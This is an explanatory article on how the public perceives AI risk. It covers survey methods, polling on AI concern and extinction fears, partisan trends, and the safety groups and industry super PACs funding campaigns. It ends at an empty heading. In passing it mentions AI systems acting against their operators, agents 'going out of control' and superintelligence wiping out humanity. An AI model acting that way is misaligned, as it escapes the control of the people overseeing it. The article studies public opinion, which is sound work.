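# Public understanding of AI risk: what campaigns and personal stories do to it

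## What does it mean to understand AI risk, and how is a change in opinion measured?

Public understanding of AI risk is what people outside the field know and believe about the harms that artificial intelligence causes now or may cause later. Pollsters measure it, mostly with short surveys. Campaign groups, film-makers, journalists and the families of people who came to harm try to change it. Many of the ideas researchers use to study it come from the 1970s and 1980s, when social scientists tried to explain why the public and experts disagreed so sharply about nuclear power and toxic waste. They used the term "risk perception" for a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is.

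Surveys about AI cover many harms, including lost jobs, harm to children, bias (a system that treats some groups worse than others), misuse by criminals or attackers, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The most extreme is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. The worries people report depend partly on the list they are given. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, ranks cybersecurity as the top concern worldwide, ahead of manipulation, lost privacy and lost jobs, with bias lower down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania, covers 13 areas of life, from jobs to household utility costs. Neither loss of control nor extinction is among them, so a respondent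 whose main fear was extinction could express it only through a general question about AI's impact on the country.

Systemic harm arises from how companies build, sell or use a technology across a society, often with no single visible victim. Suppose thousands of employers buy the same software to screen job applications, and it marks down anyone with a gap in their work history. Carers and people who have been ill get fewer interviews, but each sees only their own rejections and cannot tell that the software was the reason.

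### Five things a message can change

A campaign that sets out to "raise awareness" may change any of five things, and they need not move together.

Strictly, awareness is whether a person has come across the subject; the Annenberg Public Policy Center asks how much people have heard, read or seen about AI. Factual knowledge is harder to measure because researchers need answers they can check. Concern is how worried a person is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures something close to concern by asking people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". It separately asks whether AI requires regulation, which measures a different outcome, support for a policy or willingness to act. That outcome also includes voting, donating and refusing to use a product.

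The remaining outcome is salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others. Measured salience depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the polling firm Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of US voters chose AI as the single biggest issue facing the country, and 4% put it first or second. In October, the pollster AP-NORC let people name several issues as among the most important to their vote, and 35% included AI, as EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported. The polls were four months apart, but most of the gap in their results probably comes from the difference in the questions. An issue's salience can also be low but rising. In a poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more in a year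 than any other.

Support for a policy can be broad even when the issue has low salience. In another AP-NORC poll, eight in ten US adults said they want their government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), but they could say so without giving anything up.

The Annenberg data give the clearest example of one measure of opinion rising while another shows no clear change. The centre interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and again in summer 2026. Across the full samples, opposition to new data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on) in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to tell from chance. Using the data-centre figure to measure worry about AI would therefore have wrongly suggested a sharp increase.

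### Why more concern is not better understanding

Understanding a risk means knowing what the harm is, how it happens, who it affects and roughly how common it is. A film's music alone can raise concern without adding to this understanding.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested something closer to knowledge. They gave 960 Americans short scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot, and asked part of the sample what might go wrong. About 27% of the answers named hallucination, in which a chatbot presents invented material as fact, and 28% named poor or unsatisfactory output. Hardly anyone mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, though both are prominent in publicly reported incidents. The researchers suggest that people notice the faults they see on screen. If so, systemic harms would be the hardest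 to learn about from experience. The finding is limited because 93% of participants already used such tools, and the non-users were more likely to mention data collection.

Naming a risk can also draw out concern that people don't feel when they consider a situation involving that risk. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) had 139 students rate their concern about 12 named risks, such as job displacement, and then judge ten realistic applications, such as automation in a factory, with no mention of the risk involved. The students were substantially more concerned about the named risks than about the risks in the applications. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since describing an application also brings its benefits to mind. But a campaign that teaches people the name of a risk, and then measures their concern by asking about the risk by name, will look more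 successful than it was.

Knowing more about AI does not raise or lower fear in any simple way. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. They were more likely to see AI as magical, and differences in how much people feared for humanity did not explain their greater openness. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users had heard the most about AI, and 29% of them expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Familiarity may calm people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it, and one survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

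We can say that people misjudge a risk only if we have something to compare their estimates with. For measured harms, we do. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) cites research in which people's estimates of the main causes of death were related to how much media coverage each cause got, and anyone can check such estimates against death records. Some present AI harms have partial counts, which miss unreported cases. Extinction has no base rate (how common something is in the whole population concerned) and never will. Estimates of that risk can only be compared with expert opinion, and experts disagree widely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both cite serious researchers who agree with them. If an audience's estimate rises after a lecture, the lecture changed their minds, but whether it made their estimate more accurate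 is disputed. Researchers can still test whether the audience can now explain the argument.

Values also complicate the comparison. Technical analysts usually multiply probability by magnitude. By that measure, a hazard that kills 100 people every year is equal to one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Someone can dread the second more without making an arithmetic mistake. Kasperson and colleagues note that people also weigh whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and within their control. In *Public Perception of AI is a Signal*, the consultant Warwick says AI has two qualities that the psychologist Paul Slovic identified in reactions to nuclear and chemical hazards: dread (how catastrophic and uncontrollable a hazard feels) and the unknown (how new and scientifically uncertain it seems).

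### How a risk grows or shrinks on its way to the public

Few people experience most of these harms directly, so their understanding depends heavily on who tells them about the harms and how. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasises. One article about a data centre may focus on construction jobs, another on electricity bills and a third on the dangers of the AI systems it runs. All three can be accurate and still leave readers with different opinions, because each brings different considerations to mind. A frame may also present an issue through one person or through a trend, and this choice matters for personal stories.

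Kasperson and colleagues, whose work was partly funded by the Nevada Nuclear Waste Project Office, tried to explain why hazards that experts rated as minor could cause enormous public reactions. In their account, signals about an event pass through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, the news media, activist groups and friends. Each station filters and interprets the signals, adds or drops information, and passes on the result, so the risk seems larger or smaller to the people who receive it. They list four features of information that may make a risk seem larger: volume, open dispute among experts, dramatisation, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud. People's responses then have effects of their own. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of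 reactors worldwide. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, consumption of that cheese from all producers, including French competitors, fell by over 25%.

The process can also make people less concerned about a risk. The 1988 paper lists smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious, well-documented hazards that drew little public interest. The reaction to an event also depends on what it seems to foretell. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little stir beyond their families, because people think they understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests worse to come. Ordinary conversation can also amplify perceived risk. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment by Moussaid and colleagues in which perceived risk grew as a message on a controversial topic passed along a chain of people.

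The framework has a weakness that affects any claim that the public misjudges a risk. It makes no distinction between a "true" risk and a "distorted" one, yet it treats smoking as underrated, which requires comparing public reaction with an expert measurement. It was also proposed as a "fledgling" scheme, and whether it would ever predict which risks would cause alarm was left open. Applied after the event, it fits almost any outcome, since a risk that caused alarm is counted as amplified and one that did not is counted as attenuated.

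### Four ways to measure a change

A probability survey samples the population at random, so its results represent that population within a known margin of error. For Annenberg's survey of 1,320 adults, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points. Results from panels that anyone may join can't be assumed to represent the population in this way. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Repeating a good survey can show that opinion has changed, but not why.

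A survey experiment can show whether a message changes people's opinions, because it assigns people at random to different messages and compares their answers. On average, the groups are then alike in everything but the message. But the setting is artificial, because participants see a message they might otherwise have scrolled past, and they usually answer within minutes.

A pre/post study questions the same people before and after a message, often with no control group. Such studies are cheap, and organisers of talks and screenings can run them, but without a control group they can't separate the effect of the message from that of anything else that happened in between. The audience has also usually chosen to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of this kind at Harvard University, took one question from a well-known 2023 statement that reducing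 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70% of US voters agreed with that statement in a 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll, so an audience's starting opinion depends on who attends.

A field evaluation studies a real campaign under ordinary conditions, for instance by comparing towns that saw the advertisements with similar towns that did not. It may measure votes or calls to legislators as well as opinions. It comes closest to what a funder wants to know, but it is expensive, and the towns may differ in ways nobody recorded.

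An invented example shows why a control group matters. A researcher asks two randomly assigned groups whether AI worries them, and 50% of each group say yes. One group then watches a film about AI risk and the other a film about gardening. Afterwards, 62% of those who saw the AI film say yes, as do 56% of those who saw the gardening film. A pre/post study of the first group alone would put the AI film's effect at 12 points. But concern also rose by 6 points among people who never saw it, perhaps because of that week's news or because the first interview had made them think about AI. The film's effect is therefore (62 − 50) − (56 − 50) = 6 points.

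Even that figure has a margin of error. With 200 people in each group, the difference between the two final percentages is uncertain by nearly 10 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 1,000 in each, the margin falls to about 4 points. Using each person's first answer narrows it further, so Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, recommend asking people both before and after in most randomised experiments.

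### Answering to please, and forgetting

Even with a control group, results can be distorted because people who have just watched an alarming film, unlike those who watched the gardening film, can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) defines demand effects as distortions that arise when participants try to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis. The paper reviews the evidence and concludes that the danger is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

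Researchers can measure this problem by provoking it on purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) manipulated what participants believed the researchers wanted across 11 standard tasks, and estimated bounds on the distortion that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They call typical effects "probably modest", but on a yes-or-no question that splits people 60 to 40, 0.13 standard deviations is about 6 points, as large as the whole effect of the invented film. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, were more reassuring about online studies after repeating five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants. One possible explanation, offered by Sood and discussed in the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), is that people who barely read the materials will not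 pick up hints either. If so, they will also miss much of the message, and the experiment will understate its effect on someone who listens. For field evaluations, a World Bank blog post lists the usual precautions, including having different people run the survey and the programme, leaving time between the two, and recording what participants do as well as what they say.

An effect can also fade over time, which is called decay. Suppose the researcher returns after a month and finds 58% of the film group worried and 56% of the control group. Two of the six points have lasted. Suppose instead that both groups are at 62% because a news story has reached everyone. The film's effect is now zero, though nobody has forgotten anything. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by following up with both groups, and some people drop out before the follow-up. Annenberg kept 93% of its respondents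 over four months, which is unusually high. If the viewers who drop out are the ones the film irritated, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original audience was.

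## What do people now believe about the risks of AI?

More Americans take a negative view of AI than a positive one. Roser, of the statistics site Our World in Data, compared five probability surveys from 2026 by the Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Each pollster asked a different question, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Strong feelings were mostly negative too. In the Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

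Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, compared with 37% and 18% in 2021. The 2021 figures are not perfectly comparable, because Pew then opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

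Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned share jumped from 38% to 52%. It then stayed between 50% and 52% up to June 2026, but only because changes in two age groups offset each other. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Opinion may have moved again since June. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, a Pew report from December (Park, 2026), reports that more people worry AI is moving too fast, and that young adults are driving a rise in concern about the environment and education.

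Other pollsters report different trends, so whether concern is rising depends on the question and the years compared. Gallup (2026), which surveyed 3,270 adults in May with Bentley University, reported that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most sharply among the young. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

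### How the choice of answers changes the result

Some of the differences between surveys come from the answers on offer. People who are torn or undecided will often take a middle answer if they can. Pew and Annenberg both offer one, and more than a third of their respondents chose it. Quinnipiac has people choose between more harm and more good. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll that asked 1,000 registered voters to weigh AI's drawbacks against its benefits. For *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), the survey firm Verasight instead let people agree or disagree with each feeling separately.

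| Poll, all 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June (McClain and Park) | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% equally both |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% equal, 8% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Harm or good in daily life | 53% | 34% | 13% no opinion |
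| NBC News, February–March (The Washington Times) | Costs against benefits | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Verasight, July | Anxious? Excited? (two questions) | 61% | 48% | does not apply |

The share of people who were positive was 34% in the Quinnipiac and NBC polls, where few chose a middle answer, and 9% or 18% in the polls where many did. The polls also asked about different subjects, so the middle answer can't explain the whole gap. Verasight's two figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% of its 1,690 respondents were both anxious and excited, and can't be classed simply as optimists or pessimists.

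### Which harms people expect

In Annenberg's surveys, Americans were most pessimistic about AI's effect on personal privacy, where 69% expected a negative impact, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area where optimists clearly outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%, though Annenberg asked about it in the spring and about the other three in the summer.

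People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. About 30% of the sample were not working, so the share among workers was nearer four in ten. Many people also suspect AI companies' motives. When CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults in May, 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers and 71% thought they were trying to advance science and medicine, so many people must believe both.

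People raise social harms as often as economic ones when pollsters ask about them. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, a survey report from Elon University, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 69% of US adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people. The group Clearer Thinking asked people to rate 16 concerns in October 2025, and they rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control highest.

### Why most people fear for human survival and few put it first

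In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." The wording makes it easy to express concern, because someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it "could potentially" happen. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing so.

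More strongly worded questions usually produce lower figures. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll of 3,008 voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026, roughly a quarter thought extinction from AI likely. Earlier polls asked about concern that AI would "cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) found 43% concerned, and a survey of 1,110 adults a year later found 36%, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported. These figures can't be read as a trend because the samples, dates and questions differ. Depending on the poll, the share of Americans who fear extinction can be anything from a quarter to three quarters.

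The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI, got a result that seems to contradict Quinnipiac's. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that existential risk came last of six themes in its test of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. News of this finding can easily turn into "people worry least about extinction", but the foundation was testing messages. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. (Whether such messages actually change anyone's mind is a separate question, which later experiments address.)

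Quinnipiac asked people to rate their concern, while Seismic made them choose between concerns, and the two methods can produce different results from the same opinions. If a hundred people all rated their worry about jobs at 9 out of 10 and their worry about extinction at 8, a pollster who asked for ratings would correctly report that all of them were highly concerned about extinction, and a pollster who made them choose would correctly report that nobody put it first. Seismic's data show the same contrast. Around 60% of people in various polls, including its own, were concerned about losing control of AI, yet in its June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In The Argument's poll, roughly a quarter of respondents thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

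Most people who believe humanity may be in danger from AI plainly don't put that danger above their other concerns, even though it would seem to outweigh them. They may think it distant, doubt that they can do anything about it, or not have thought about the question until a pollster raised it. The polls don't show which of these is true, and a campaigner would need a different message for each.

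People's views on policy are consistent with widespread but moderate worry. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. Quinnipiac found that 30% favoured stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% favoured slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

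### Britain, Asia and elsewhere

Concern has grown in Britain too. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after a week of public warnings, and Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in general. Even so, half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

Pessimism about AI's effect on work extends beyond rich English-speaking countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about AI's effects on both jobs and economic inequality, and a mix of concern and excitement about AI overall.

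Attitudes to AI differ across Asia. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that 40% of Generation Z in India and 39% in Indonesia called the dangers of AI "very serious", about the same as in the United States (40%), but only about 13% did in China, and the shares in Japan and Thailand were similarly low. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries, which the Social Science Research Council summarised, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than average to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. India's high figure in the GlobeScan survey is compatible with Asia's optimism in the Ipsos survey, because GlobeScan's figures cover only young people, and someone can expect large benefits while thinking the dangers very serious.

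People in some international surveys also seem more likely to name AI as a top concern than people in American polls. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). As in AP-NORC's October poll, people could name several concerns, which tends to raise the figure.

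### What people know, and what they expect

Surveys measure people's knowledge of AI far less than their worry about it, and they mostly rely on people's own assessment of what they know. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing, according to the summary in HispanicAd's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In another global study from that year, about half of respondents felt they did not understand AI or when and how it is used. Two in five had some training or education in it, but three in five said they could use it effectively. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* adds that people in emerging economies reported more training and literacy than people in advanced ones.

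Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a gap in the United States between how much people know about AI and how much they think they know. This gap weakens any finding that rests on self-assessment. In the late 2024 poll, for instance, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. This shows that people who feel well informed are more worried. It doesn't show that knowledge leads to concern, or that these people could explain how AI would cause extinction.

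Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that public opinion is increasingly disconnected from the views of experts and insiders, according to a newspaper report carried by Newswav (2026). The public's worries included jobs, the economy, elections and relationships.

In a survey of Americans by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI and 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%.

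### The parties have changed places

Republicans in the United States used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, they were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that by June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. A year later, they were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

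That seven-point gap is small compared with some others. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a 24-point gap in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. One reason is that YouGov's figure counts only the strongest answer, so it leaves out Republicans who think the risks are serious but not very serious. Pew's poll was also three months older. YouGov's use of a panel that people sign up to join is probably not the main cause, because AP-NORC's probability sample produced a gap almost as wide that same month, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. The pace of development had by then also become linked to the president. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that Donald Trump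 had argued against slowing down because China would gain an advantage.

Nearly all the growth in concern about AI ending humanity was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The national figure barely moved from 46%, so an evaluator who tracked only that figure would have missed both changes. Support for strict regulation has not split in the same way, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey in favor.

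### What made concern rise?

Campaigns about AI risk grew over these years and are now well funded. Personal use of AI, fear for jobs, recorded incidents and warnings from inside AI companies also increased. A national trend can't separate the effects of causes that grew together, but it can show where a simple explanation fits poorly.

In Pew's figures, the share of Americans who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share rose by 12 points and general concern about AI rose by 16, as one would expect if fear for jobs were causing the concern. But among people aged 50 to 64, general concern fell from 56% to 47% even though the expectation of job losses rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, so something else must have outweighed their view of the job market.

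Personal use of AI doesn't explain the anxiety any better. Rainie and Anderson found that weekly use of chatbots and similar tools rose from 52% of adults in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. But if using AI made people anxious, heavy users should be the most negative, and in Annenberg's data they are the least negative. Worry is still common among users (48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey), and the pattern may have changed over time. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Frequent users in 2023 were early adopters, though, and probably an unusual group, and the question was about extinction rather than AI's general effect on the country.

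Recorded AI incidents have more than tripled since ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to the Stanford index, but Pew's measure of concern did not change for most of that period. Incidents could still matter if a few famous cases affect opinion more than the total number does, and Trippenbach and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of recent years, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. However, searches measure curiosity rather than belief, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue for campaigns about everyday harms, so they had a reason to favour this reading.

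The effect of the sudden warnings of September 2026 on public opinion is hard to isolate. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly, and a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, as SmarterArticles recounts. Company leaders called for a slowdown. YouGov then reported rising worry in both Britain and the United States, but the share of Americans expecting more harm than good in their daily lives was no higher in Quinnipiac's September poll than in March. The warnings may have changed what people fear from future systems without changing what they expect from the ones they use. Or the rise in worry may have come from news about AI agents going out of control, which Quinnipiac mentions alongside the warnings. Both reached the whole country in the same few weeks, so pollsters had no control group.

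The largest jump in Pew's series is no easier to explain. It came in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, the best-known open letters appeared and news coverage of AI rose sharply. The polls are equally consistent with a campaigner's claim that the letters caused the jump and a sceptic's claim that ChatGPT did.

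## Who is trying to change public opinion on AI, and through which media?

Non-profit safety groups that fear people will lose control of AI are paying to change public opinion in the United States, and so are technology executives and investors who oppose strict regulation. Other organisations, with far less money, campaign about existing harms, such as biased software. Both the safety groups and the industry now pay creators to make videos and posts for their followers on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

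### The campaigns that warn about AI

Donors worried about existential risk spent most of the past decade trying to convince experts and officials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, they put hundreds of millions of dollars into non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Safety groups have only recently made a serious effort to reach the general public, mainly through online video.

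The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to ban the development of superintelligence (AI that would surpass human abilities), started its Digital Media Accelerator in 2025 to fund creators. By April 2026 it had paid for 30 projects, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The accelerator's page for applicants, *Digital Media Accelerator*, lists YouTube explainers, a daily TikTok news account and a podcast series among the projects it might fund. The institute especially wants creators who will keep returning to the subject. Since September 2026 it has favoured content about the industry's race to replace people, about incidents and growing harms, and about losing control of advanced systems.

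In February 2026 the institute also launched Protect What's Human, an $8 million advertising campaign for regulating AI. In *Protect what's human*, Combs describes two of the 60-second advertisements. One asks whether children will grow up with real friends and teachers and be able to think for themselves. The other celebrates the workers whose "hands built America". Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's death, endorsed the campaign. Neither advertisement, as Combs describes them, mentions extinction, which fits the Seismic Foundation's message test, where existential risk came last. But such advertisements could win support for regulation without teaching viewers anything about the danger that most worries their funder.

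ControlAI, a British non-profit that aims to prevent superintelligence, talks openly about extinction. It works with YouTube creators, often for a fee, and gives viewers a tool for writing to their representatives. ControlAI (2026) counts 14 videos between December 2024 and January 2026, with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them.

The Frame Fellowship supports creators for a period instead of commissioning individual videos. Its first fellows, about a dozen experienced creators, spent eight weeks on the programme and had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work and videos about catastrophe both counted. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora, whom a safety group in California would struggle to reach by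 itself.

Longer works supply much of the material. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and the documentary *The AI Doc* covers the same threat. The film's trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube when the Inquirer published its article, though this doesn't measure how many people saw the film. A book's ideas can also reach people who haven't read it through interviews, such as the unsponsored one that YouTube presenter Hank Green did with one of the book's authors on his personal channel.

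The largest audience figure is for Team Human's autumn 2026 petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The creators who signed it have more than 300 million subscribers, 83 million of them on Mark Rober's channel. Someone who follows three of the channels is counted three times in that total, and many subscribers may never hear of the petition. It calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators signed for different reasons; one wanted to protect the environment, and another wanted to fight misinformation.

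### Money from the AI industry

People who build AI or invest in it have given far larger sums. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise unlimited money to influence elections), opposes rules that it believes would constrain innovation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it has raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Its main opponent, Public First Action, wants safety regulation and has received $40 million from Anthropic, so the fight over regulation is partly between AI companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI developers and leading figures in the industry at more than $180 million.

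Most of this money is spent trying to change who sits in Congress, and much of the resulting advertising has nothing to do with AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One group with money from Leading the Future told Utah voters that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Groups with money from Public First Action also changed what they said about Donald Trump to suit the audience. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

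Public opinion may have influenced the two super PAC networks more than they influenced it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for and against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. They then cut back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. Observers of campaign finance and the industry told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

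Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, has tried to reach the public through social media influencers. A marketing agency working for it offered them deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans, according to an investigation by the journalist Taylor Lorenz in WIRED. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad Campaign* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reproduces parts of the investigation. In a sample script, the influencer has "just learned" that China could get their children's data and take American jobs, and ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The script frames AI as a race between countries, which makes regulation look like a handicap without mentioning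 it. It also presents a paid message as something the influencer happened to learn.

Build American AI started with lifestyle and family influencers whose followers lean left, then looked for political commentators, business leaders and men who post about lifestyle. It also promotes data centres as a source of jobs. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026), a critical newsletter article, reports that the group is spending tens of millions of dollars on this and has said it holds $50 million in reserve, about six times the budget of Protect What's Human. Build American AI also has the harder job, since 61% of respondents in Annenberg's summer survey already opposed nearby data centres.

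### Groups that campaign about present harms

The Algorithmic Justice League, known for its work on bias in facial recognition, has a much smaller budget. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* records a grant of $710,144 for the two years to August 2027. The grant funds research and "creative science communication projects" that make the public and policymakers more aware of AI's harms to society.

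The European AI & Society Fund, a group of donors, is offering grants to organisations to find better ways of talking about AI. Its *Building Narrative Power* programme has a €2 million budget and will make at most 15 grants of up to €150,000 each, for work on data centres, jobs and young people's lives. The fund believes that technology companies have persuaded governments that Europe is in a race which only those companies can win for it, and that rules protecting the public would make Europe lose. Build American AI's script describes the same race. Recipients must develop frames and test messages on particular audiences, and the fund wants to learn which ones change minds and lead people to act. The grants start in February 2027, and the work must finish by September 2028.

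Campaigns about AI's present harms and campaigns about extinction are less clearly separate than they once were. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, but also of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

### How media partnerships work

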